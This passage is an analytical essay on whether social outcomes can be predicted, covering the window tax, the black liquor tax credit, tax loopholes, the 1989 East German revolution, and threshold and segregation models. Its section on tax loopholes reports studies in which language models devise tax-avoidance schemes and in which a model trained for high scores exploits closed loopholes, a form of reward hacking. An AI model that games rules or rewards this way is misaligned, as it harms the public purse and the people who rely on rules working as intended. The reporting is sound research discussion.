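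Later figures count against other explanations for the popularity of nine windows, such as how builders liked to lay out a house front. In 1761 Parliament extended the tax to houses with eight or nine windows, at a shilling a window, so an eighth window added 96 pence to the tax. Among 170 houses from 1761–65, 28.2% had seven windows and 2.9% had eight. In the earlier sample, only 3.0% had seven. The later houses were in Wiltshire and Hampshire, so the figures do not show the same owners closing up windows, but it is hard to see why builders in southern England would have had a separate taste for seven.

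In 1766 Parliament lowered the threshold again, to seven windows. The historian Dorothy George, whom Schwab and Oates quote, reported that the number of houses in England and Wales with exactly seven windows then fell by nearly two-thirds.

### What the rates could not tell anyone

The schedule shows where the peaks will be but not how high, because their height depends on how much people value windows. It also does not show how much harm the tax does. Economists measure part of this harm as excess burden, which is what taxpayers lose beyond the tax they pay. For example, a family that wanted eleven windows and settled for nine paid no tax but lived in a darker house.

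Schwab and Oates estimated the excess burden with a simulation of 1,000 households that wanted different numbers of windows. Each household chose the number that was best for it, first without the tax and then with it. The tax reduced the average from 15.9 windows to 13.9. The excess burden was 62% of the tax paid by households that stopped at a notch, and about 14% of the tax paid by all households together.

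These figures are rough. The two economists found no direct evidence of what a window cost, so they assumed that a tax of 6 pence doubled the price. They also chose the model's other settings to reproduce the peaks at nine and fourteen windows in the records, so its fairly good match to those peaks is not a separate test of the model.

More distant effects were harder to predict. In 1781 typhus killed 52 people in Carlisle, and a doctor, John Heysham, traced the outbreak to a house where six poor families had blocked every window they could do without. No one could have predicted the outbreak from the tax rates. Heysham's explanation is doubtful. Lice spread epidemic typhus, so crowding probably mattered more than stale air.

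Parliament had less excuse for failing to foresee the blocked windows themselves. People had already demolished chimneys to avoid the hearth tax, as Glantz (2008) notes in *A Tax on Light and Air*, yet the early window tax law did nothing to stop them closing up windows. Many owners boarded up their windows before the assessor came and reopened them afterwards. In 1718 the tax office blamed falling revenue mainly on stopped-up windows and on local magistrates who excused whomever they liked.

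In 1747 Parliament set a fine of 20 shillings for each window that an owner reopened without telling the tax surveyor, so by then it plainly knew that people would give up windows to save tax. Yet the same act introduced the three notches in the table, which gave honest owners a strong reason to brick up a tenth window for good.

### Black liquor

The American case involved a subsidy instead of a tax. Most pulp mills make pulp for paper by cooking wood chips in chemicals that separate the fibres from lignin, the substance that holds wood together. This leaves black liquor, a liquid containing the lignin and the used chemicals. Since the 1930s, mills have burned it in boilers that recover the chemicals and supply much of the mill's heat and power. They did this for decades without a subsidy because it saved them money.

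In 2005 Congress created a tax credit for alternative fuels in a highway law. A business could claim 50 cents for each gallon of alternative fuel that it mixed with a taxable fuel such as diesel. The law limited the credit for unmixed alternative fuel to fuel for motor vehicles or boats, but it set no such limit for mixtures.

The list of alternative fuels originally included liquid "hydrocarbons" made from biomass (plant and other organic matter). In December 2007 the Tax Technical Corrections Act replaced "hydrocarbons" with "fuel", which made black liquor a good fit for the list. It had been a poor fit before because hydrocarbons contain only hydrogen and carbon, and the lignin in black liquor also contains oxygen.

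The credit was meant to encourage companies to replace fossil fuel, but it paid mills to add diesel to the black liquor they already burned. Guidance from the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) required a mixture to contain at least 0.1% taxable fuel by volume. A mill could therefore add one gallon of diesel, which cost a few dollars, to 999 gallons of black liquor and claim $499.50. If the credit came to more than the fuel tax the mill owed, the government paid the difference in cash.

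The published cost figures cover different sets of recipients. The forecast of $61 million a year was for everyone who would use the credit. In April 2009 the journalist Christopher Hayes reported in *The Nation* that the ten largest paper companies might collect as much as $8 billion that year. International Paper, the largest, recorded about $2.1 billion in credits for 2009, before income tax. Most tallies for the whole industry that year are between $6 billion and $8 billion. The credit for black liquor expired at the end of 2009.

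At 50 cents a gallon, the forecast $61 million would pay for 122 million gallons of fuel. International Paper's credits alone correspond to more than 4 billion gallons. A mistake about prices or about how eagerly companies would respond could not plausibly explain a gap that large, so the forecast must have left out black liquor altogether.

The cost was therefore predictable in practice as well as in principle. Anyone who knew roughly how much black liquor the mills burned could have multiplied that amount by 50 cents. But only someone who knew about both paper mills and the wording of the credit would have thought to do the calculation. Congress did not foresee the cost, and the mills noticed the opportunity within about a year of the change.

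The government foresaw the next problem. A 2008 law offered a tax credit of up to $1.01 a gallon for fuel made from cellulosic material such as wood, and IRS lawyers concluded in 2009 that black liquor could qualify. In March 2010 Congress excluded it, effective from the start of that year. Congress's tax estimators forecast that this would save nearly $24 billion over ten years. This forecast is for a different credit, so it should not be added to the $6 billion to $8 billion.

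### Merton's list

The American sociologist Robert Merton gave a general account of such failures in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936). He pointed out that unanticipated consequences can be welcome, as they were to the paper companies, and listed five reasons why people fail to anticipate the effects of their actions.

Merton's first reason is ignorance. People often lack the relevant knowledge, and since acquiring it takes time and effort, it can be sensible to act without it. The second is error, as when someone considers only part of a situation or assumes that what worked before will work again. The third is the "imperious immediacy of interest", or wanting the immediate result so much that one does not consider what else will follow. Fourth, people may act on basic values that seem to require an action whatever its consequences. Finally, a public prediction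 can change the behaviour it predicts. Merton's example was Marx's forecast that wealth would concentrate in ever fewer hands, which encouraged workers to organise and so slowed the process.

The black liquor credit is mostly a case of error. The drafters had vehicle fuels in mind and did not ask what else the new wording covered. If nobody involved had heard of black liquor, one could call it ignorance, but Merton's remark about the cost of finding out would be only a weak excuse, because a few calls to industries that burn plant matter would have cost almost nothing compared with $6 billion.

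The window tax fits immediate interest better. The government needed money quickly, and the original law was supposed to last only three years. The demolished chimneys had already shown what people would do, so ignorance does not explain the blocked windows. If the tax contributed to typhus, that was a result of ignorance, because nobody in 1781 knew how the disease spread. By 1747 Parliament expected people to block their windows and kept the tax anyway, so from then on the blocked windows do not belong on Merton's list.

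The window tax also has something in common with Merton's self-defeating predictions. The number of windows was a rough guide to a family's wealth until the tax gave families a reason to have fewer. Economists call this Goodhart's law: a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it.

Merton's list explains why people did not foresee something, but not whether they could have. People could have foreseen what happened in both of these cases.

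### Whether a loophole is emergent

There is a good argument that neither case involves emergence. A single householder can brick up a window, and a single mill can add diesel to its black liquor, whatever anyone else does. The total cost is the sum of what each taxpayer saves or collects, so it is what Lewes called a resultant. By contrast, one baker in Spain could not have raised the price level alone.

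This argument treats the taxpayers as the parts. If we treat the rules as the parts instead, some loopholes look quite different. *Shelter Check* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2022) describes a case that depended on two rules written for separate purposes.

In 1974 the IRS ruled that a company that had exchanged its own shares for shares in another company had a "basis" of zero in the shares it received. Basis is roughly what the tax system treats the owner as having paid for an asset. A zero basis normally hurts the taxpayer, because the whole sale price then counts as taxable profit.

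A separate rule, section 956, taxed an American company when its foreign subsidiary put money into American property, such as shares in an American company, to stop companies from bringing foreign profits home untaxed. The rule measured the investment by its basis. The accounting firm PwC noticed that if a foreign subsidiary acquired American shares in the way the 1974 ruling described, their basis would be zero, so no tax would be due. The subsidiary could then send cash to America tax-free. The IRS revoked the ruling in 2006, after the scheme came to light.

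Neither rule allowed this by itself, and the ruling had looked like bad news for taxpayers. In another case, business owners used tax-free retirement accounts to own companies that collected tax-free commissions on exports. Congress had created this type of company more than two decades before the accounts, and a court allowed the combination because Congress had enacted both. In *Hacking the Tax Code*, Bruce Schneier compares such loopholes to software bugs that arise because parts of the code can interact in so many ways. He adds that lobbyists put other loopholes in on purpose, so those surprise only people who weren't told about them.

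The PwC scheme meets the minimum for emergence, since the two rules together allowed something that neither allowed alone. The black liquor credit is a milder example, because the two rules it needed, the 2005 rule for mixtures and the broad 2007 definition of fuel, were in the same section of the tax code. The window tax is not an example, because one schedule was enough to cause the bricked-up windows.

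Even so, calling the scheme "emergent" adds little. The hard part is picking out the two relevant rules, the 1974 ruling and section 956. Once somebody has done that, a tax lawyer can derive the result in a few steps, so the scheme is not emergent in Bedau's stricter sense, which requires that only simulation could reveal it.

### Looking for loopholes in advance

Blair-Stanek and colleagues counted about 1.7 million words in the US tax code and 11.4 million in the regulations, besides tens of thousands of rulings and court decisions. They proposed software called Shelter Check that would search all of this for combinations of rules that reduce tax. Judges, Congress and the IRS could use it to check drafts before issuing them, and change any that opened a loophole.

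Suppose there are 100,000 existing rules and every loophole combines two of them. Checking one new rule against the rest means looking at 100,000 pairs, while checking all the existing rules against each other means looking at about 5 billion. If loopholes can combine three rules, the existing code contains about 167 trillion three-rule combinations. Checking each law when Congress passes it therefore takes much less work than searching the whole code later.

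Tax advisers could use the same software to find loopholes and sell them quietly. The three researchers therefore recommended requiring taxpayers to report any scheme that they or their advisers had found with AI tools not available to the public.

Schneier wondered what would happen if somebody gave a machine-learning system the whole tax code. He called the idea "still science fiction, but it's not stupid science fiction". Researchers have since tried smaller versions of it.

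Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, translated selected company and tax laws from several countries into a program. They had a computer try many ways for an imaginary multinational to set up subsidiaries and pass a patent between them. If the law had no loopholes, arrangements that did the same business should have left the company with about the same profit after tax. Some left it with far more, and the most profitable relied unusually often on two Dutch provisions used in the "Dutch sandwich", a well-known scheme that routes profits through the Netherlands to a tax haven. The search worked, but the researchers had picked a famous scheme and included the laws it needed, so they already knew there was a loophole to find.

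Translating laws into programs by hand is slow, and language models may solve that problem. In *Law and Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) used them to turn American tax forms and their instructions into programs. The best version calculated all 51 test returns correctly, while the best model working directly on the returns got 66% right. But the people who write a tax form have already settled most questions about what the law means, and many loopholes depend on those questions.

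Language models can also work from the legal text. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025), the Shelter Check researchers tested two models from 2024 on 36 known schemes. For each scheme, they gave the models the relevant laws, the taxpayer's situation and the goal, but not the steps. A tax expert graded the answers. One model produced a fully working scheme in 11 cases and the other in 7. Since the researchers supplied the relevant laws, the models did not have to search through 5 billion pairs. Models have improved a great deal since then, so current ones would probably score higher.

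One of the 11 schemes appeared to be new. It used a shared investment fund to give one investor most of a paper loss and the other investors most of the matching gain. The expert had given it the top grade, which was for schemes that work legally. But *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2025), by the same researchers, concludes that it would probably lose in court. The two judgments are hard to reconcile, and they show how much even experts have to guess about what a court will accept.

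The models were worse at recognising schemes that fail. The researchers changed one step in each of the 36 known schemes so that it could not work, then asked three newer models whether the altered scheme was at least arguable. The answer was yes for 12, 14 and 20 of the 36, depending on the model. The 2022 proposal had treated false alarms as the less serious kind of mistake because lawyers can reject them. But if only one pair of rules in a million produced a false alarm, a search of 5 billion pairs would give lawyers 5,000 false alarms to check, and many tax lawyers charge over $1,000 an hour.

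In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) took 32 sets of real rules, on subjects from air tickets to bankruptcy, and removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes. They then trained a language model to score as highly as it could under the old rules, without asking it to look for loopholes. Its strategies exploited 61% of the loopholes that the amendments had closed, and 80% in the set on international company tax.

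This is good evidence that an ordinary search for high scores turns up loopholes, but weaker evidence that a model can find unknown ones, since it may have read about these in news reports and policy documents. The same model found 54% without further training when the researchers sampled many answers from it. Another language model stood in for the institutions and calculated the scores, so nobody tested the strategies on a real tax office.

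Scott Shapiro (2026), in *Posting Through the Singularity*, writes that machines can find loopholes before lawyers do. That is plausible for loopholes like PwC's, which exist entirely in legal texts, but the black liquor loophole would have been harder to predict. A program given only the law could have alerted Congress in 2007 that the credit now covered any liquid fuel made from plants. It would also have needed data on what paper mills burn to predict that this would cost billions.

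## The East German revolution of 1989

Congress could have found out about black liquor by asking the paper mills. It was much harder to find out how close East Germany was to a revolution, because people who disliked the government had good reason not to say so.

The communist Socialist Unity Party had ruled East Germany since 1949, and in 1961 its government built the Berlin Wall to stop people from leaving for the West. In the summer and autumn of 1989 thousands left anyway, through Hungary or through the West German embassy in Prague. The historian Gale Stokes considers this exodus very important in leading to the unrest at home, as he explains in the interview *What do you think led to the unrest in East Germany?*

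Many who stayed joined demonstrations in Leipzig on Monday evenings. On 9 October thousands of people filled the city's Karl Marx Square. According to *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*, no group organised the gathering, and the government did not try to crush it. Nine days later Erich Honecker, the party's leader, lost his post.

At a press conference on the evening of 9 November, Günter Schabowski, a party spokesman, announced new rules for travel to the West. A journalist asked when they would take effect. The government had planned for them to start the next day, but Schabowski improvised and said that, as far as he knew, they took effect immediately. Crowds went to the crossing points in Berlin. Harald Jäger, a border guard, ignored his orders and opened the gate, as Major (2014) recounts in *Excerpt from Behind the Berlin Wall*. East and West Germany united less than eleven months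 later.

### Who expected it

Pollsters had been asking West Germans since 1951 whether they expected a united Germany in the foreseeable future. In 1983, 2% said "absolutely" and 5% "probably". By 1989, after reforms in Poland and the Soviet Union, these figures had risen to 6% and 17%, according to Scheuch's *Survey Results on German Reunification (1951–89)*, but more than three-quarters of West Germans still did not expect it. On 18 November, nine days after the Wall opened, the Los Angeles Times (1989) warned that people who imagined the two countries rushing to unite were forgetting that four foreign powers still administered the ground in Berlin.

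These forecasts concern reunification, not the revolution itself. In February and March 1990, the Allensbach Institute, a polling organisation, asked East Germans whether they had expected the revolution, a question added to its survey at the request of the economist Timur Kuran. Most respondents said they had not. People tend to exaggerate what they foresaw, so the true share who expected it was probably even smaller.

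### Hidden opinions

In *Now out of Never*, Kuran (1991) blamed the surprise on preference falsification, his term for publicly supporting something one privately opposes. East Europeans who hid their dislike of communism misled their governments, foreign observers and one another. Each would protest only if enough others did, and nobody could see how many others each person needed.

Kuran published his theory in April 1989, before the revolution. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) drew on the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions. In its model, a person choosing which side to support in public considers both how others will reward or punish the choice, which depends on how many people are already on each side, and the discomfort of saying something they do not believe. They do not consider whether the revolution would make life better, because one person's choice hardly affects whether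 it happens.

The people who hate the government most will therefore switch sides first, while the opposition is still small, and the government's sincere supporters will switch last. Each group that switches makes it safer for the next to follow.

Kuran's diagrams show why a country can look calm just before this happens. In one, nobody publicly supports the opposition, and this will last unless something convinces people that its share of public support is above 50%. If that happened, its support would climb to 80%. In another, the opposition has become better at rewarding its supporters. Its public support is still zero, but it would climb to 100% if people came to believe that its share was above 20%.

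Kuran calculates a country's "revolutionary potential" by subtracting the push it needs from the shift that would follow. This gives 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 in the first case and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 in the second. An observer who counted demonstrators would find none in either country and could not tell which was closer to revolution.

A secret poll might have told them apart. Kuran accepts that a citizen could in principle poll other citizens, but doing so would take time and money and mostly benefit other people. Some communist governments did collect such data. Czechoslovakia's official bulletin on public opinion carried a reminder to pollsters not to show it even to friends, and an institute in Leipzig surveyed young East Germans.

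Publishing an honest poll might also have started the revolution, since people who learned that most of their neighbours were discontented would have had less reason to keep quiet. A prediction of revolution based on the poll could then have been self-fulfilling, the reverse of the self-defeating predictions on Merton's list.

### A hundred people in a square

The sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) shows how much can depend on a single person. Granovetter defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must join a riot before that person will. He imagines 100 people in a square. One has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, another has a threshold of 1, another 2, and so on up to 99.

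The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. There is now one rioter, so the person with threshold 1 joins in. That makes two, which is enough for the person with threshold 2. This continues until all 100 people are rioting.

If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the first rioter still breaks a window. But everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters, so the riot ends with only one.

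| Rioters so far | People willing to riot, first crowd | People willing to riot, second crowd |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3, but the riot never gets this far |

The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. A reporter would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as respectable people watching a lone troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

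In general, r(t+1) = F(r(t)), where r(t) is the share of the crowd rioting at step t and F(r) is the share whose thresholds are no higher than r. The riot stops growing when F(r) = r, because everyone willing to join at that size has already joined.

The example is artificially neat, but more natural crowds can be just as sensitive to small changes. Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. At most about six people rioted until the spread (the standard deviation) passed about 12.2, when the number jumped to nearly 100. He could find no obvious sociological reason for the jump, which comes entirely from how the thresholds combine.

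This meets the minimum for emergence, because the outcome depends on how people react to one another and nobody can infer it from their average willingness to riot. But anyone who has the list of thresholds can easily derive it. A revolution that worked like this would be predictable in principle, and the hard part would be getting the list.

Granovetter concedes that thresholds are hard to measure before people act. A person's threshold also depends on the situation, so it can differ from one riot to the next. It may be possible to estimate thresholds from similar cases. David Dozier studied when women in 23 Korean villages adopted family planning. He used 18 villages to link thresholds to the women's characteristics, then predicted the outcome in the other five. When those characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, many predictions were close to 100% accurate.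 Granovetter advises caution, because Dozier could not have measured some of the characteristics beforehand. For East Germany, there was also no set of similar revolutions from which to estimate thresholds.

Large crowds may be less sensitive to small differences between people than Granovetter's crowd. The people in his model follow their thresholds exactly, whereas real people sometimes act on a whim. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, added a little randomness to each person's decision. Surprisingly, this often made the outcome easier to predict. In the second crowd, for instance, the riot restarts if one person joins before their threshold is reached, because there are then two rioters.

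They simulated groups of 100 people at the critical spread of 12.2. When everyone followed their thresholds exactly, a quarter of the riots reached nearly everyone and the rest failed. When people's behaviour was slightly random, almost all riots reached everyone within 25 steps. In groups of 1,000 this took 10 steps, while the outcomes in groups of 10 remained hard to predict.

If East Germany resembled the large groups, its revolution did not depend on any particular person being in the square. But the randomness also made some outcomes less predictable. In groups with too few people willing to go first, riots that would always have failed without randomness sometimes succeeded. The simulations used invented crowds, so they cannot show which kind of crowd East Germany was.

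### Whether anyone could have predicted it in principle

Some writers go further and argue that certain social events are unpredictable in principle. *Social Emergence and Unpredictability* (Lohse, 2025) examines three arguments for this view and rejects them all. If any of them worked, the social world would contain strong emergence.

The sociologist Niklas Luhmann argued that organisations do not always turn the same input into the same output. How a company responds to a tax reform depends on its goals, staff and channels of communication, which result from a long chain of earlier decisions, each shaped by the ones before it. To predict the response, an outsider would need to know this history in great detail, which Luhmann thought impossible. Interviewing the staff and reading the files would not be enough, because the staff's minds also have long histories that nobody can inspect.

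Lohse replies that social scientists do not need to look inside anyone's mind. They study what people do, the rules and roles they work under, and patterns that recur in many organisations. This is enough to predict roughly what an organisation will do.

The reply is convincing for ordinary days. "Border guards obey orders" is a rough prediction of this kind, and it was a good guide for 28 years, until Jäger opened his gate. Lohse also relies on interviews and surveys, which work badly when people hide their opinions. Still, this only shows that the guards' behaviour was hard to predict in practice. Someone who knew enough about Jäger and the crowd in front of him might have predicted what he would do.

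Whether the revolution was predictable depends largely on how rough a prediction may be. Lohse accepts one that explains a development and forecasts it with above-average probability, even if it gets details wrong. By that standard, "East Germany will probably have serious unrest within ten years" would count. He admits that critics may find this too generous to people who think a system's behaviour follows from its parts. A critic could reasonably expect a prediction to give the right year, if not the day the Wall would open, and Lohse does not show that anyone could have made such a prediction.

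A system is chaotic, in the mathematical sense, if it follows fixed rules but tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially. No measurement of the starting state is perfect, and if the error doubles every day, it is about a thousand times as large after ten days. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately would then extend useful forecasts by only ten days.

The philosopher Achim Stephan cites the fall of the Wall, when an improvised answer at a press conference changed the politics of two countries. He holds that nobody could have forecast this, even in October 1989. Chaos does not make a system unpredictable in principle in the strict sense, because a being with perfect measurements and unlimited computing power could still predict it. Lohse nevertheless grants that the barrier to prediction would be permanent for humans, and he is willing to call that a limit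 in principle.

His main objection is that nobody has shown that East Germany was chaotic. Showing this would require equations that describe the system and measurements confirming that small differences grow in the required way, not just a good story about a small cause with a large effect. It is not even clear whether the system is East Germany, both Germanys or the whole Cold War. Economists still disagree about whether stock markets are chaotic, even though they have far more data to work with.

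This is a good objection to the word "chaos", but Stephan may not need the word. In Granovetter's square, changing one person's threshold can change the number of rioters from 100 to one, yet that number soon settles, so there is no chaos in the mathematical sense. Lohse's demand for equations does not rule out small causes having large effects without chaos.

The press conference also may not have changed much. By 9 November the demonstrations had grown, Honecker had gone and the government had decided to relax the travel rules. Without Schabowski's mistake the Wall might have opened more slowly and in a more orderly way. Lohse suggests that anyone who doubts this example should consider the earlier decision to let the refugees in Prague leave for West Germany, which would have been hard to predict that summer. But that decision may not have changed much either, since refugees were also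 leaving through Hungary. Small events can affect the details of a revolution without changing its general direction.

The third argument adapts C. D. Broad's view of chemical compounds. Social scientists might be unable to work out how a new kind of group would behave, even if they knew everything about how individuals behave alone and in every other kind of group. In that case, they would have to observe such a group and accept the law connecting its members to its behaviour as a basic fact about the world.

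Lohse replies that what looks like a basic law may only reflect ignorance of the parts. Broad's own example suggests this, since quantum theory later explained much of chemical bonding. Chemists in the 1920s knew a great deal about atoms, so their failure to derive the properties of compounds was some evidence that it could not be done. Social scientists know much less about individuals, so their failure to derive social phenomena is not similar evidence.

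That leaves the question open, since the same ignorance prevents anyone from showing that group behaviour can be derived. Granovetter's model does derive the size of a riot from individual thresholds without a special law. But a defender of Broad could reply that thresholds are specific to a situation, so they might not be knowable from how people behaved elsewhere. Dozier predicted thresholds in some villages from what he had learned in others, which is modest evidence against this reply.

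None of the three arguments shows that the revolution was unpredictable in principle. The evidence fits unpredictability in practice much better, because the missing information existed at the time, in opinions that people kept to themselves.

### Predicting fragility and predicting the month

Someone can be right that a regime is fragile without knowing when it will fall. Suppose each month there is a 2% chance of an event large enough to bring down a fragile government. The chance that it falls within five years is then about 70% (1 − 0.98⁶⁰). A forecaster could confidently predict that it will fall within five years but not in which month, because no month has more than a 2% chance.

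In a 1969 book, the Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik questioned whether the Soviet Union would survive until 1984. It survived until 1991. Unlike most experts, he rightly doubted that it would last, but a reader who relied on his date would have given up on the forecast seven years too early.

Fragility is therefore the better thing to try to predict. Kuran's concept of revolutionary potential is one measure of it. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* used a computer model of his theory to study which conditions make such cascades more likely, including how much citizens know about what others are doing. East Germany had some visible signs of fragility in 1989, above all the number of people leaving. But in Kuran's theory, the hidden opinions that make the date of a revolution hard to predict also conceal much of the fragility. For example, the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position to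 be very secure in September 1977, 16 months before he fled.

### Why it looked inevitable afterwards

Alexis de Tocqueville wrote that the French Revolution took the world by surprise and yet was the inevitable outcome of a long process. Kuran thinks both impressions have the same cause. Before a revolution, people hide their grievances, so the revolution seems unlikely. Once it succeeds, they can safely air those grievances, and historians find so many that the revolution seems inevitable.

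After a revolution, people also have a reason to revise their own past, so many claim to have opposed the old government for years. Memory can distort their accounts further. Kuran cites 1975 experiments by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff on how learning the outcome of an event changes people's judgment of how likely it had been.

Kuran predicted that writers would be able to fit a revolution to almost any social theory, and they have explained East Germany's in quite different ways. The Albert Einstein Institution's *Nonviolent Struggle and the Revolution in East Germany* mainly credits mass demonstrations and mass flight. The historian Stephen Kotkin argued that the communist establishment brought itself down, and called the country "a Ponzi scheme that fell in a bank run". A reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought this argument spoiled his book. Kotkin's comparison fits Granovetter's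 model quite well, since depositors in a bank run also act when they see enough others acting.

Any of these explanations could be true without the revolution having been inevitable. *#MeToo as a Revolutionary Cascade* points out that history runs only once, so we cannot check whether a small change would have stopped a successful revolution or made a failed one succeed. Granovetter could compare two crowds because he invented them, but historians of East Germany can study only what happened, and they already know the outcome.

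The surprise therefore faded partly because people forgot how unlikely the revolution had seemed. Kuran's explanation did not make the next revolution much easier to foresee, since observers who accept it still can't see what people in another country are hiding. In 1991 he predicted that revolutions would continue to surprise the world, and the Arab Spring did so twenty years later.

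## Schelling's coins: neighbourhoods that separate on a board

Observers of East Germany could not see how many others had to be protesting before each person would join. In a model by the American economist Thomas Schelling, every position, preference and rule is visible, so missing information cannot explain why the outcome is hard to foresee.

Schelling (1971), in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, asked how two recognisable kinds of people could come to live apart without anyone organising it. He was mainly interested in racial segregation in American cities, but his model was abstract enough to apply also to boys and girls or to officers and enlisted men. He represented people with two kinds of counters, placed along a line or on a board, and assumed they all had the same modest preference, that at least half of their neighbours should be of their own kind. Each person in the model reacts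 to their neighbours much as each person in Granovetter's square reacts to the rioters. Schelling suggested that readers could check the results with a roll of pennies, a roll of nickels and a sheet of paper marked in squares.

### A row of ten coins

Ten coins in a row are enough to show how neighbourhoods separate. Each coin stands for a person, whose neighbours are the two coins on each side. People near the ends have fewer neighbours, and are content if half of those are like them. Taking turns from left to right, discontented people each move to the nearest place that would satisfy them, between two others if necessary.

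| | Row (P = penny, N = nickel) |
|---|---|
| Start | P P N P P N N P N N |
| After the first move | P P P P N N N P N N |
| After the second move | P P P P P N N N N N |

At the start, the third, fifth, sixth and eighth coins are discontented. The third, a nickel with four pennies around it, moves right past two pennies to a place with two pennies on one side and two nickels on the other.

That move also means the fifth and sixth coins no longer need to move. The fifth, a penny, had only one penny among its four neighbours and now has two. The sixth, a nickel, has gained a second nickel. The eighth coin, a penny among four nickels, then moves left past three nickels and joins the other pennies. Every coin now has enough neighbours of its own kind, and the pennies and nickels have separated completely.

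Across all the coins, 12 out of 34 neighbours (35%) were of the same kind at the start and 28 out of 34 (82%) were at the end, although the rules required no more than half for any coin.

Schelling used a row of 70 people of two kinds and counted four neighbours on each side. At first 26 were discontented. After two rounds of moves everyone was content, and the row had separated into six blocks, each of one kind, with 8, 15, 10, 15, 16 and 6 people. On average 81.5% of a person's neighbours were of the same kind, and 30 people had no neighbours of the other kind.

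Schelling then tried a board of 208 squares with 138 counters, where a counter's neighbours were those on the eight surrounding squares. At the start, about half of the average counter's neighbours were of its own kind. By the end, the share had risen to about four-fifths for one kind and five-sixths for the other. When he moved the counters in a different order, they separated even further, and two-thirds of them had no neighbours of the other kind.

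### What is surprising about it

Schelling wrote that he knew everyone would have at least half their neighbours of their own kind, as they wanted, if the moves ever stopped. He could also have guessed that the moves would stop, because each person who joins others of the same kind makes them more likely to stay. He was surprised by how far the separation went beyond what anyone wanted.

The preferences do not require this separation. If the two kinds of people alternated in a long row, everyone would be satisfied except near the ends. Blocks of five would also satisfy everyone, but the blocks that formed averaged about twelve people. The extra separation comes from the moves. A penny that leaves a mixed area makes that area less attractive to the remaining pennies, and its arrival elsewhere can make a nickel there dissatisfied.

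The strength of the preference affects separation more than one might expect. When everyone on the board wanted about a third of their neighbours to be of their own kind, like neighbours outnumbered unlike ones by less than 1.5 to 1 in the end. When they wanted half, the ratio was more than 4 to 1. A stronger preference has three effects that multiply one another: more people are discontented at the start, each of them moves to a more uniform area, and their moves upset more of the people who had been content.

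The preferences are also hard to infer from the pattern. In another trial, people wanted three of their own kind nearby and did not care how many of the other kind there were. Just over 75% of neighbours still ended up alike, so an observer who saw only the board might wrongly conclude that people were avoiding the other kind.

The model shows that mild preferences are enough to separate people, but not that they did so in any real city. Schelling left out organised discrimination and differences in income, and accepted that individual choice might be only the third most important cause of segregation. *The Schelling Model* (2012), a page of notes on the subject, goes further and denies that the model has anything to do with the origins of racial segregation in America.

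Some of the results stopped being surprising once Schelling explained them. When one kind of coin was more demanding than the other, it ended up only slightly more separated, because whenever a penny has a nickel for a neighbour, that nickel also has a penny for a neighbour. The more demanding kind also ended up closer together, which Schelling wrote was to be expected, "but only after one has learned to expect it".

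### Derivable, but only by simulation

Schelling found most of his results by moving counters and watching what happened. In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) made the need for such simulation the defining feature of weak emergence. In a system whose parts change according to fixed rules, a system-level state is weakly emergent if and only if it can be derived from those rules and the system's external conditions, but only by simulation.

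The external conditions are the starting state, anything that later enters from outside, and the result of any chance event. In Schelling's row, the rules determine how people move, the external condition is the starting order of the 70 people, and the system-level state is the final set of six blocks.

Many systems can be predicted without a simulation. *Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) gives the example of a bacterium that divides in two, as do all its descendants in every generation. Counting the new bacteria one by one takes 1,023 additions for ten generations. But the formula 2ⁿ gives the number after n generations directly, so the size of the population is not weakly emergent.

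The definition concerns which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them. Bedau imagines a being that calculates far faster than any human. It would finish a simulation sooner, but it would still have to go through every step if the state is weakly emergent.

### Whether a simulation counts as a prediction

Bedau accepts that running the simulation before the event can, in principle, predict the outcome with complete certainty. But he puts "predict" in quotation marks when the only method is to watch the behaviour unfold step by step. He adds that some people may agree with the philosopher M. A. Stone that this is not prediction at all.

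Lohse takes this to be Bedau's own view and uses Schelling's model to argue against it. If a real neighbourhood worked like the model in every relevant way, a computer could simulate the moves and show the final pattern before it appeared. Scientists routinely call such results predictions. If they were wrong to do so, most forecasts from models that simulate individuals would not count as predictions. Lohse adds that Stone left room for counting a simulation as a prediction if it finishes before the event.

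Lohse is right about the word, although Bedau had only reported the opposing view and did not clearly endorse it. A forecast has to arrive in time to be useful. Families take years to move and a computer takes seconds, so a simulation of a neighbourhood can easily be early enough. But with coins on a table, simulating the game means playing it, so the answer arrives no sooner than the event. Weakly emergent behaviour can therefore be predictable in practice, but predicting it takes many steps. It also requires knowing the starting positions and preferences, which was the difficulty in East Germany.

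### What mathematicians proved without moving the coins

Lohse also states that nobody can deduce the patterns in Schelling's model without simulation. Lohse quotes Schelling's remark that there is "no simple correspondence" between individual incentives and collective results, but Schelling denies only that the connection is simple.

Schelling worked out part of the connection himself, with an argument that doesn't require moving any coins. When one kind is scarce, its blocks are larger. In a random row, a scarce kind will rarely have four members among eight consecutive people, so there are few places where a newcomer of that kind would be content. The members who move all go to those few places and form large blocks.

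Mathematicians later proved more general results. Zhang (2004) credits H. Peyton Young with first seeing, in a 1998 book, that the theory of systems with random changes could be applied to Schelling's model. Young studied a variant in which people live along a line. *Schelling Segregation with Strategic Agents* (2018) summarises his theorem as showing that, under certain conditions, total segregation is "stochastically stable" with high probability.

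Suppose people usually move only when it suits them, but occasionally make a random mistake. If the mistakes are rare enough and the process runs long enough, the line will spend nearly all its time completely separated. Roughly, this is because it takes more mistakes to break up a separated line than a mixed one.

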